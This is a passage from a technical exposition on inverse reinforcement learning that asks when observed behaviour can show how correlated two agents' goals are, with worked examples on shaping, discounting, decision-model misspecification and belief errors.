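$C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two compatible sets, and the range from $\rho_{\min}$ to $\rho_{\max}$ is the correlation interval. A claim about the two agents is identified only if it holds for every pair. "Their goals are positively correlated" is identified when $\rho_{\min}$ is above zero. If the interval runs from -0.2 to 0.9, the claim is not identified, even if most pairs satisfy it. (Constant rewards have to be left out, because they have no correlation with anything.)

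### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate give a general version of this reasoning for a single agent in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns what an observer would see, such as a policy. Two rewards belong to the same group if $f$ returns the same data for both. Even unlimited data can reveal only which group the agent's reward is in.

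With two agents there are two groups, and the pairs to check have one member from each.

The framework includes a lemma that if one kind of data can be computed from another, the first is at least as ambiguous as the second. For example, an agent's top choice can be computed from its full ranking, so if full rankings can't settle a claim, top choices can't either.

Skalse and Abate measure the size of a group by its diameter, the largest distance between any two of its members. Their standard distance runs from 0 to 1 and converts to a correlation by the formula used for EPIC, $\rho = 1 - 2D^2$. When two agents with the same decision model produce the same data, both rewards lie in one group, and its diameter gives the lower end of the correlation interval. When their data differ, we have to compare two groups, and neither diameter is enough.

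### Three outcomes, then ten

Suppose both agents choose A from the options A, B and C, and we weight the outcomes equally. As in the previous section, we can treat each reward as a direction on a circle and the correlation as the cosine of the angle between two directions. The rewards that rank A highest fill an arc of 120 degrees. Two directions in that arc are between 0 and 120 degrees apart, so the correlation lies between -0.5 and 1.

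The pair (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) gives the lowest correlation, -0.5. Here Agent 1 likes A and B equally, and Agent 2 likes A and C equally. If each agent strictly prefers A, the correlation can get arbitrarily close to -0.5 but cannot reach it. The same is true of the other endpoints below that depend on ties.

If Agent 1 picks A and Agent 2 picks B, their choices rule out only a correlation of exactly 1 between their rewards. Rewards of (10, 0, 5) for Agent 1 and (0, 10, 5) for Agent 2 fit these choices and have a correlation of -1. Rewards of (10, 9.9, 0) and (9.9, 10, 0) also fit, and their correlation is above 0.999.

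Full rankings tell us more. Each of the six possible rankings fills an arc of 60 degrees, which gives the following intervals.

| What the observer knows | Correlation interval |
|---|---|
| Both pick A | -0.5 to 1 |
| Agent 1 picks A, Agent 2 picks B | -1 to 1 |
| Both rank A over B over C | 0.5 to 1 |
| A over B over C, and A over C over B | -0.5 to 1 |
| A over B over C, and B over C over A | -1 to 0.5 |
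| A over B over C, and C over B over A | -1 to -0.5 |

Learning more about one agent does not always narrow the interval of possible correlations. If both agents pick A and we then learn that Agent 1 ranks B above C, the interval is still -0.5 to 1, because Agent 1 may like B almost as much as A while Agent 2 likes C almost as much as A. Even knowing Agent 1's reward exactly may narrow the interval a lot or hardly at all. If Agent 1's rewards for A, B and C are (10, 0, 0), its correlation with any other agent that picks A is at least 0.5. If they are (10, 9, 0), the correlation can be as low as -0.42.

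The same choice by two agents is less informative when they have more options. It reveals only one favourite for each agent, but the correlation depends on how they value every option. With ten options, Agent 1 may like A and five others equally and place no value on the remaining four, while Agent 2 likes only A and those four, all equally. Both can pick A, yet their correlation is -0.82. For an odd number $n$ of options, the lowest possible correlation is $-(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is -0.5 for three options and -0.98 for 101.

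These lower ends assume that each agent chose its best option. Suppose we scale each agent's rewards to run from 0 to 1 and allow its choice to fall short of the best by up to 0.1. With three outcomes, the lower end for two agents who both pick A drops from -0.5 to -0.65.

The interval also does not indicate which correlations are likely. If each agent's three values are independent draws from one normal distribution, about 94 per cent of the pairs who both pick A have a positive correlation. But assuming a different distribution will give a different figure for the same choices.

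### What a shared ranking guarantees

Two agents can rank all $n$ outcomes identically and still have quite different goals. Identical rankings guarantee a correlation of only $1/(n-1)$, which is 0.5 for three outcomes and 0.11 for ten.

To see why, we can build any reward with a given ranking out of simple pieces. Number the outcomes from best to worst and let $T_k$ be the "top $k$" vector, which gives 1 to the best $k$ outcomes and 0 to the others. A reward that follows the ranking is a constant plus

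$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} (r_k - r_{k+1})\, T_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward of the $k$-th best outcome. None of the differences is negative, so every such reward is a mixture of the same $n-1$ vectors with weights of zero or more. With (10, 9, 0), for example, the weights are 1 on $T_1$ and 9 on $T_2$.

For $j \le k$, the correlation between two of these vectors is

$$\rho(T_j,T_k) = \sqrt{\frac{j\,(n-k)}{k\,(n-j)}}.$$

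The correlation between two pieces is smallest when $j$ is 1 and $k$ is $n-1$, where it equals $1/(n-1)$. Two mixtures of pieces cannot have a lower correlation than this. If we subtract the averages and scale every piece to length one, the inner product of two mixtures is at least $1/(n-1)$ times the product of their total weights, and the length of a mixture is at most its total weight.

In the worst case, one agent cares only that its favourite outcome happens, and the other cares only that the worst one does not. Offered any two outcomes, they never have opposite preferences, but they are indifferent between different pairs. Their correlation is $1/(n-1)$, which equals 1 for two outcomes because there is then only one comparison to make. Two agents with exactly reversed rankings have a correlation of at most $-1/(n-1)$.

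If two agents rank the outcomes the same way, their rewards must be positively correlated when all outcomes are weighted equally, but the minimum possible correlation is small when the list is long. To raise that minimum, the observer needs to learn how strongly the agents prefer some outcomes to others, for instance from their choices between lotteries.

### Compatible sets in larger problems

In a problem with many states, the compatible set of an optimal agent is still a list of linear constraints. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write it down for agents that may also fall short of the optimum. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of its time, discounted, that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. A reward $R$ is compatible if some function $v$ of the state satisfies

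$$v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] \ge R(s,a) \;\text{ for all } s,a, \qquad (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)] - \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,R(s,a) \le \varepsilon.$$

The left condition makes $v$ at least as large as the best return available from each state. The right condition limits how far the agent's own return may fall below that level. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the agent acts optimally.

A computer can quickly check whether a given reward meets these conditions. Finding the two ends of the correlation interval is harder, because the correlation is not a linear function of the two rewards and a search can stop before reaching them. A single compatible pair of rewards with a correlation of -0.3 is enough to refute a claim that the agents must agree, but such a pair may exist even if the search doesn't find one.

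Kim and colleagues combine several agents by keeping only the rewards compatible with all of them, so adding an agent can shrink the set of rewards but never enlarge it. They prove that a new agent is certain to shrink the set if the agent's $\varepsilon$ is below the share of time it spends on state-action pairs the others never visited, divided by the number of pairs the others did visit. For example, if the others visited 20 pairs and the new agent spends 30 per cent of its time on different pairs, the set is certain to shrink if the new agent's $\varepsilon$ is below 0.015, on a scale where all the rewards add up to one.

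This is a sensible way to learn a reward that several imperfect agents are known to share. It cannot establish whether two agents share a goal, because pooling their data presupposes that they do. A constant reward fits every agent, as Kim and colleagues point out, so some reward always fits both agents, even if their goals differ. To test for a difference by checking whether any reward fits both, one would have to exclude rewards that are constant or nearly so, and choose a threshold for "nearly".

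For agents that act optimally over several steps, these sets are usually wide. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in a problem with one state and two actions, two rewards can share all their optimal policies and still rank the other policies differently. They expect the diameter of the largest group to be large in most cases, but they do not compute it.

### Decisions with several steps

For noisy agents making a single choice among A, B and C, the interval of possible goal correlations shrinks to one value. Suppose Agent 1 takes A, B and C in 67, 24 and 9 per cent of cases, and Agent 2 in 67, 9 and 24 per cent. The logarithms of these frequencies match rewards of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) up to an additive constant, so the goal correlation is 0.5. If we knew only that both agents usually take A, the correlation could be anywhere from -0.5 to 1.

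With several steps, the formula of Cao and colleagues given earlier shows what is left open, and its derivation is short. Write $\lambda$ for the temperature, which is $1/\beta$. The value of an action, for an agent that allows for its own future noise, is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big).$$

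The agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

The observer knows $\pi$ but not $V$. Substituting any function $v$ for $V$ in the formula gives a reward $R$ that is compatible with $\pi$. Because the action probabilities in each state sum to one, $v$ satisfies the equation that defines the value function for $R$. That equation has only one solution, so $v$ is the value function of an agent with reward $R$, and that agent's policy is the observed $\pi$.

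*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) finds the same limit for robots with continuous actions. Demonstrations show which actions the demonstrator prefers in a given state, but not how good that state is compared with others.

Two agents have two free functions between them, and varying these can give the raw correlation almost any value. Take the two states x and y from the previous section, with a discount factor of 0.5 and the transitions xx, xy, yx and yy. Agent 1 gets 1 for arriving in y, so its rewards are (0, 1, 0, 1). Agent 2 gets 1 for staying in its current state, so its rewards are (1, 0, 0, 1). At a temperature of 1, Agent 1 chooses y 73 per cent of the time from either state, and Agent 2 stays 73 per cent of the time. Suppose the observer knows both policies exactly.

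In both of these rewards, $v$ is the same at x and y. Adding a number $c$ to $v(y)$ changes the rewards for the four transitions by $(0, -c/2, c, c/2)$ but doesn't change the policy. The next table shows the effect when the transitions are weighted equally.

| Added to $v(y)$ for Agent 1 | Added to $v(y)$ for Agent 2 | Raw correlation | Correlation after removing shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
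| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.998 | 0 |
| 20 | -20 | -0.998 | 0 |

Adding larger numbers brings the raw correlation as close to 1 or -1 as we like, so the interval for the raw measure covers almost the whole range from -1 to 1, although both policies are fully known. Even adding 1, which is no bigger than the rewards themselves, moves the correlation from 0 to 0.45, or to -0.45 if the additions have opposite signs.

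The last column uses the STARC canonical form with a randomly moving agent as the fixed policy. The correlation in this column does not vary, because every reward in an agent's compatible set has the same canonical form. For noisy agents watched in one known environment, removing the shaping reduces the correlation interval to a single number. Skalse and Abate state the result for one agent, that each group has diameter zero in the environment where the observer watched the agent, under any measure that is both sound and complete. A different canonical form or weighting may give a different number, so a report of the correlation should name both.

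An unknown temperature does not affect the correlation, because a wrong $\lambda$ only rescales the canonical reward. This holds even if the two agents have different temperatures. If Agent 2 in the single-choice example were twice as noisy, it would take A, B and C in about 51, 19 and 31 per cent of cases. Assuming a temperature of 1 would then give rewards of (1, 0, 0.5) instead of (2, 0, 1), and the correlation with Agent 1 would still be 0.5. But Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong temperature is the only mistake about a noisy agent that is guaranteed to preserve its ordering of policies. The temperature must also be the same in every state, which excludes an agent that is careful in some states and careless in others.

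### Why the number may not carry over

The single number is valid for the dynamics and discount factor the agents had when the observer watched them, and a small change in either can reverse it.

Agent 1 again has the rewards (0, 1, 0, 1), and a new agent, Agent 3, has (0, 11, -20, -9). Agent 3 gets 11 for moving into y, -9 for each step it stays there and -20 for leaving. At a discount factor of 0.5, the two rewards differ only by shaping, so the agents have identical policies and a correlation of 1. Starting from x, moving to y and staying there forever is worth 2 to both agents, and staying in x is worth 0.

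Now suppose both agents are slightly more patient, with a discount factor of 0.6. For Agent 1, going to y and staying is worth 2.5. For Agent 3, the repeated 9-point penalties now weigh more, and the same plan is worth $11 - 9 \times 0.6/0.4 = -2.5$, so it stays in x. After we remove the shaping for the new discount factor, Agent 3's reward is -1 for arriving in y, and the correlation between the two agents is -1.

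Skalse and Abate prove that this holds generally. If the discount factor changes at all, and the agent's actions affect where it goes, every set of rewards that the old data could not distinguish contains rewards that are at the maximum distance of 1 from each other under the new conditions. The same holds if the dynamics change in even one state. Two agents with identical policies in the old environment may therefore have any correlation from -1 to 1 in the new one.

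The theorem covers the worst case, which can require strange rewards. In the example, the change in patience multiplies a difference of $c$ in $v(y)$ by 0.1, so $c$ must be below -10 to outweigh a reward of 1. If the discount factor moved only from 0.5 to 0.51, $c$ would have to be below -100. Someone who can argue that the agents' rewards are not so large and so finely balanced can extend the correlation to nearby environments. The argument has to come from knowledge about the agents, because their behaviour in the original environment is the same either way. Watching them in a second environment would also help.

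### How a shared estimator makes agents look alike

In practice, few people compute the whole compatible set. Most run an algorithm that returns one reward per agent, then correlate the two rewards. The data determine only part of each reward, and the algorithm fills in the rest. If it does so the same way for both agents, the agents will look more alike than the data justify.

Suppose there are five possible outcomes, A to E, but the observer has only seen the agents choose between A and B. Agent 1 chose A and Agent 2 chose B. The algorithm starts with a guess of (5, 5, 10, 0, 5) for both agents' rewards and changes it just enough to put the chosen option 2 points ahead of the other. Its estimates are (6, 4, 10, 0, 5) for Agent 1 and (4, 6, 10, 0, 5) for Agent 2, which have a correlation of 0.92. The only evidence is one disagreement, and the similarity comes entirely from the guess about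 C, D and E, which the observer has no data on.

The general formula shows how strong the effect is. After subtracting the averages, let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the parts of the two estimates that come from the data, and let $u$ be the part that the algorithm supplies to both. If $u$ is at right angles to $d_1$ and $d_2$, as here, the estimated correlation is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{d_1 \cdot d_2 + \lVert u \rVert^2}{\sqrt{(\lVert d_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2)(\lVert d_2 \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2)}}.$$

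In the example, $d_1 \cdot d_2$ is -2, $\lVert d_1 \rVert^2$ and $\lVert d_2 \rVert^2$ are both 2, and $\lVert u \rVert^2$ is 50, so the estimated correlation is 48/52. As $\lVert u \rVert$ grows, the estimate approaches 1 regardless of the data. With no data, the algorithm returns the same initial guess for both agents, so the estimated correlation is exactly 1.

A guess can have this effect even when it doesn't look like an opinion about outcomes. An algorithm that selects the simplest reward may return (1, 0, 0) for any agent that picks A. It would then return (1, 0, 0) for two agents with true rewards of (10, 9, 0) and (10, 0, 9), giving a correlation of 1 when the true correlation is -0.34.

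In sequential problems, we also have to choose the free function $v$. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes how a normalisation constraint picks out one reward from the many that fit. The simplest choice is to use the logarithm of the policy as the reward, which sets $v$ to zero. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods, which look for the most random behaviour that fits the data, tacitly treat $v$ as constant and so assume the agent is myopic. If two agents who plan ahead want different things but need the same first steps, such a method will attribute the same immediate wants to both.

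*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* fixes $v$ by least squares, choosing the compatible reward that is smallest on average over the states and actions the agent visits. This is well defined for one agent. But two agents with different policies visit different states, so the criterion weights them differently and can give different values of $v$ even where the agents' goals agree. One should convert both results to the same canonical form under the same weights before comparing them.

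Algorithms that start from a separate random guess for each agent make the opposite error and understate how alike the agents are, because the parts of the rewards filled in by the guesses are unrelated.

*MA-UITD* (2026) presents a method for inferring rewards from recordings of several agents. In one task, two agents shared the cooperative goal of spreading out over a set of landmarks. The method correctly recovered nearly identical reward maps for the two, while a rival method returned markedly different ones. But a task with a shared goal cannot show whether the method would also recover nearly identical rewards for agents with different goals.

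The same work reports that the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones in this task. If two agents' recovered rewards are identical, and each has a correlation of 0.83 with that agent's true reward, the correlation between the true rewards could still be as low as 0.37.

Two checks are easy to run. The first is to apply the whole procedure to pairs of agents whose goals are known to differ, including agents that act at random, and see what correlation it gives. The second is to repeat the analysis with a different initial guess for each agent. If the result changes a lot, the data did not determine it.

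### What a finite sample adds

So far the observer has known each policy exactly. With a limited number of observations, the ends of the interval are themselves uncertain.

Suppose we record 100 choices from each of the two noisy agents with a true correlation of 0.5. Agent 1 will take C about nine times, and the estimate of how much it dislikes C depends on those nine cases. A standard approximation for the sampling error gives the correlation a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. With 10,000 choices from each agent, the range narrows to 0.46 to 0.54.

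Agents that make few mistakes require far more data. At $\beta = 5$, an agent with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 takes C about once in 22,000 choices. In practice, an observer of such an agent usually learns only its top choice, and should report the wide interval of correlations that this choice allows.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for noisy agents whose rewards are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories. Four times as many trajectories therefore halve the error. The paper also proves that, when the model is correct and the dynamics are deterministic, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. The paper does not assume that the agents visit every state.

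The paper's error measure limits what this result shows. It weights each direction in the space of rewards by how strongly the agent's behaviour depends on it. If a combination of features has no effect on behaviour, its weight is zero, and the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong in that direction without adding to the error. The $1/n$ rate therefore describes how fast the observer learns what the behaviour can reveal. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* has a similar restriction. Its error bounds apply to the particular reward that its least-squares rule selects, and its lower bound assumes that the shaping is already fixed.

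When the reward isn't identifiable, one can instead estimate the whole set of rewards compatible with the observed actions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which studies a player who responds noisily to another player's strategy, describes the standard approach, which measures the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true one. This is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. The paper also explains that, in its setting, a player with $k$ actions supplies $k-1$ independent frequencies, so the player's responses to one fixed strategy cannot determine a reward with more than $k-1$ unknown parameters.

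For comparing two agents, it is more useful to estimate the whole set of compatible rewards than a single reward. If both estimated sets are close to the true ones in Hausdorff distance, and we exclude rewards that are nearly constant, then both ends of the correlation interval are close to their true values. Accurately estimating one reward from each set doesn't guarantee this. Kim and colleagues also prove that their bound on the error in the estimated set can be arbitrarily small on data where two common methods that return a single reward still have an error of fixed size. One of these methods fits a noisy-choice model to all the agents at once, which tends to assign a high reward to whatever the agents do often, even when it isn't what they do best.

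A report on two agents should therefore give the ends of the interval and, separately, the sampling error of each end.

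## Stating how each agent turns goals into actions

Every correlation interval so far depends on an assumed decision model, but the observer usually doesn't know how the agents decide. An agent that picks A may be good or bad at getting what it wants, and its choice looks the same either way.

### Behaviour fixes only a pairing

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the link between reward and behaviour a *planner*. A planner $p$ maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, errors and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

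For any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner maps that reward to $\pi$. One such planner returns $\pi$ regardless of the reward it receives. Even an observer who knows an agent's policy perfectly therefore cannot rule out any reward. If the observer knows nothing about two agents' planners, the correlation interval is -1 to 1, whatever the agents do.

Watching an optimal agent in more environments narrows down what it may want. This needn't work when the planner is unknown, because the agent may make mistakes in every environment. An assistant that tries to serve an agent without knowing its reward can also do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half of the worst regret possible.

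They give an example from poker in which Alice has a full house and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging by the odds of the cards, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and be judging by his confidence. In this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and both are consistent with her call.

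### Why the simplest pairing need not be the true one

Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits an agent's behaviour is not enough to rule out degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and they construct three degenerate pairs that are about as simple as any pair that fits.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
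|---|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | The agent wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | The agent wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | -1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | The agent always does what it likes least |

Any program for a planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour can also produce the policy $\pi$, by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the degenerate pairs. So the shortest program for a degenerate pair can't be much longer than the shortest program for the true pair.

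A degenerate reward can contain the true planner and the true reward as a subroutine, compute what the agent would do, and give that action a reward of 1. It can therefore explain behaviour across as many situations as the real goal does, without listing the rewarded actions case by case. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting running time as well as length wouldn't exclude such planner-reward pairs.

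The true pair also has a mirror image. If $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Describing the mirror image takes little more than adding two minus signs to the description of the true pair.

How much extra code these constructions need depends on the programming language. One can devise a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to exclude such languages as unreasonable, without an agreed definition of "reasonable". They also conjecture that the true pair takes a considerably longer program than the degenerate ones. They argue that a realistic account of a person must specify the size of every bias, for instance why an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. The mirror image, which is the most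 troublesome case for comparing two agents, doesn't depend on this conjecture.

### What each pairing does to a comparison

If an agent's reward is zero everywhere, that reward doesn't correlate with any other. Two programs that follow the same fixed script behave identically without sharing a goal, because neither has one.

If we assume that each agent wants to do whatever it does, goal correlation becomes a measure of how often they act alike. Suppose there are $k$ actions in every state, the two agents take the same action in a share $m$ of the states, and we weight all states and actions equally. The correlation between their inferred rewards is then

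$$\rho = \frac{km - 1}{k - 1}.$$

The inferred correlation is 1 if two agents always act alike, and 0 if they act alike in one state out of $k$, the rate expected by chance with $k$ actions. For example, two agents might have three actions in each of ten states. Both save coins in nine states, and in the tenth one buys bread and the other buys wine. Their inferred correlation is 0.85, although they may have no use for each other's purchase.

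The mirror image changes only the sign. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be 1 for an agent that maximises its reward and -1 for one that minimises it. If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the rewards we infer by treating both as maximisers, then

$$\rho(R_1,R_2) = s_1 s_2\,\rho(\hat R_1,\hat R_2).$$

If one agent is really a minimiser, the correlation has the wrong sign. If both are, the errors cancel, because $\rho(-R_1,-R_2) = \rho(R_1,R_2)$. The canonical forms used by EPIC and STARC are linear, so the same holds after removing shaping.

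When both agents pick A from three outcomes, the interval is -0.5 to 1 if both maximise or both minimise, and -1 to 0.5 if one maximises and the other minimises. An observer who knows only that the agents are of the same kind can therefore still use -0.5 to 1, but one who doesn't know whether they are must use -1 to 1.

An observer can correctly judge how similar two agents' goals are while being wrong about both goals. For example, an observer who mistakes two minimisers for maximisers will be right about how far they agree but completely wrong about what they want. The observer can then predict whether the agents will compete, but doesn't know enough to decide whether to help them.

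Two agents' goals can be hard to compare even when the agents share a decision model. The two scripted programs have the same planner, but it doesn't use their goals, so their behaviour is no evidence of what those goals are. A shared planner can also distort how strong the preferences look. Suppose both agents exaggerate the lead of their favourite, so that one with rewards of (10, 9, 0) behaves like a standard noisy agent with (10, 1, 0), and one with (10, 0, 9) behaves like one with (10, 0, 1). An observer who takes both for standard noisy agents infers a correlation of 0.98 between their rewards, when the true one is -0.34. The distortion leaves Kendall's tau unchanged.

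### When two agents can be assumed to decide alike

The assumption is safest for exact copies of a program that run with the same settings. Given the same inputs, they produce the same actions or the same probabilities of actions, so any pair that describes one also describes the other. The comparison is then nearly trivial, except for agent-relative goals. But even copies may have different information or different amounts of time to think.

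Two models from one family, such as a large and a small version trained on similar data, are a harder case. A difference in how far ahead they plan can badly distort the correlation, although a difference in noise alone does not. If the small model takes a nearby reward and the large one works towards a distant one, they may still share the same goals. If one model is a retrained version of the other, the retraining may have changed its goal or how it pursues that goal. An analysis that assumes both models make decisions in the same way attributes the whole change in behaviour to the goal.

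For a person and a program there is little reason to assume a common model. It also fails when one agent loses on purpose. A parent who lets a child win at draughts looks like a minimiser to anyone who assumes that players want to win. (Strategic reasons for hiding a preference come up later.)

One can test the assumption that both agents turn goals into actions in the same way by giving them the same goal, such as reaching a marked square, and comparing their mistakes. If both turn too early at the same corners and give up after similar delays, the assumption becomes more plausible. However, an agent may pursue an assigned goal less carefully than its own, which weakens the test.

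### Which errors in the decision model matter

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines precisely when assuming the wrong decision model is harmless. Let $f$ be the decision model that the observer assumes and $g$ the one the agent follows. The observer sees $g(R)$ and looks for a reward $\hat R$ such that $f(\hat R) = g(R)$. The model $f$ is robust to this error if $\hat R$ is always equivalent to $R$ for the purpose at hand, for instance if both rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that $f$ can explain any behaviour that $g$ can produce. This requirement fails, for example, if the observer assumes that the agent always takes the same action in a given state but the agent sometimes varies it.

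By this definition, treating a minimiser as a maximiser is about the worst possible error, because $\hat R = -R$. The same error is harmless when comparing two minimisers, because it flips the sign of both rewards. A comparison therefore only requires the correlation between the inferred rewards to equal the correlation between the true ones.

As noted earlier, a wrong noise level is the only mistake about a noisy agent that is guaranteed to be harmless. Mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic, according to Freedman and colleagues (2020), whom the paper cites. If Agent 2 took B because A had sold out, its choice is no evidence of how it ranks the two. The paper also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) with decision models from behavioural psychology. A wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

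A small example shows how an error about patience affects a comparison. Two noisy agents choose once among A, B and C. A and C arrive immediately, and B arrives two steps later. The observer knows that C is worth 0 to both agents, knows their noise level, and assumes a discount factor of 0.9. An agent with a discount factor of 0.6 that values B at 10 treats it as worth $0.36 \times 10 = 3.6$ now. The observer divides 3.6 by 0.81 and concludes that the agent values B at about 4.4.

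| True rewards for A, B and C | True discount factors | True correlation | Inferred correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 10, 0) for both | 0.6 for both | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 10, 0) for both | 0.9 and 0.6 | 1 | 0.81 |
| (5, 10, 0) and (5, 0, 0) | 0.6 for both | 0 | 0.59 |

In the top row, the error is the same for both agents and cancels. In the middle row, two agents with the same goal appear to have different favourite outcomes. A shared error doesn't always cancel. In the bottom row, it shrinks the importance of B, the only outcome on which the agents disagree, so unrelated goals look fairly similar.

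The observer can't fix this by estimating patience from the same choices. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites a result by Magnac and Thesmar (2002) that, without restrictions on preferences, an observer cannot use choice probabilities to separate the discount factor from current payoffs. In the example, an impatient agent that values B at 10 and a patient one that values it at 4.4 make the same choices with the same frequencies.

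### Agents that change their minds as time passes

Standard models assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$, seems to fit people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what an observer can infer about such agents from their behaviour.

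They use the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth -1, exercising -16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is the next step, and the rest of the plan is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better.

An agent can reasonably act on such preferences in several ways. A *resolute* agent sticks to the original plan, so it joins and exercises. A *naïve* agent joins without foreseeing its change of mind, then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the change and never joins. All three have the same rewards and discounting, so their goal correlation is 1, but they act differently. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would have to conclude that the naïve agent likes buying memberships, since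 it paid for one and didn't use it.

For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate describe exactly which rewards remain possible. The result is similar to the one for exponential discounters, but the ambiguity is a modified form of potential shaping that has no simple formula. The canonical forms described earlier remove only ordinary shaping, so they may not reduce all the remaining rewards to a single one. The correlation between two such agents' rewards may therefore be below 1 even if their policies are identical.

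Skalse and Abate also prove that behaviour generally doesn't reveal what would be best for such an agent under exponential discounting. Their result covers any environment in which every episode ends and the agent's actions affect which state comes next. For any reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour in the hyperbolic agent but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The one exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the weight the agent gives to the next step, which is 0.5 in the gym example. These theorems assume that the observer knows how the agent discounts, and Skalse and Abate leave the effect of a mistaken assumption about discounting to future work.

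### The same goal with different beliefs

An agent acts on what it believes its actions will lead to, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose two agents both value outcome A at 2, C at 1 and B at 0. The left door leads to A with probability 0.9 and otherwise to B. The right door leads to B with probability 0.9 and otherwise to A. The middle door always leads to C. Agent 1 knows all of this, but Agent 2 has the left and right doors the wrong way round.

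Agent 1 expects 1.8 from the left door and 0.2 from the right one, so it usually goes left. Agent 2 has the odds reversed, so it usually goes right. An observer who assumes that both know the true odds will infer rewards for A, B and C of (2, 0, 1) for Agent 1 and (0, 2, 1) for Agent 2, which gives a correlation of -1 when the true correlation is 1. If Agent 2 preferred B, it would usually go left because of its false belief, and the observer would conclude that two opposed agents agreed. If both agents had the odds reversed, the errors would cancel in the correlation, as they do for two minimisers.

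Rawat and Rust show how general the problem is. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, meaning sequences of decisions among a few options, would like to recover an agent's rewards, its beliefs about the dynamics and its discount factor all at once. Rawat and Rust count 321 unknowns in a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, but the policy provides only 20 numbers from which to infer them.

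The usual remedy is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from data and treat them as the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It is easier to defend for a commuter choosing a familiar route than for an agent in a new situation.

One can also fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that servers want to win the game. By also restricting the form that beliefs could take, the researchers could infer from the direction of the serves how the players thought their choices affected their chances of winning.

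Sometimes the data can separate part of an agent's preferences from its beliefs. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide with incomplete knowledge because gathering information takes effort. In a benchmark without unobserved differences in taste, their choices identify one part of the utility function even if their prior beliefs are wrong and unknown to the observer. An observer who doesn't know those beliefs can recover only some features of the other part. Under this model, one could therefore compare some of two agents' preferences without assuming that they share beliefs.

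### Whether an agent has a goal at all

An algorithm for inferring rewards returns a reward for any behaviour, including a falling stone's. So before comparing two agents' goals, it makes sense to ask whether assuming that each has a goal helps to predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

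To compute it, we take a proposed goal $U$ and form the noisy agents that would pursue it, one for every noise level. We then find the one that best predicts the observed behaviour and measure how much better it does than a random guess. In a Markov decision process with $k$ actions in every state, this is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\big)\Big].$$

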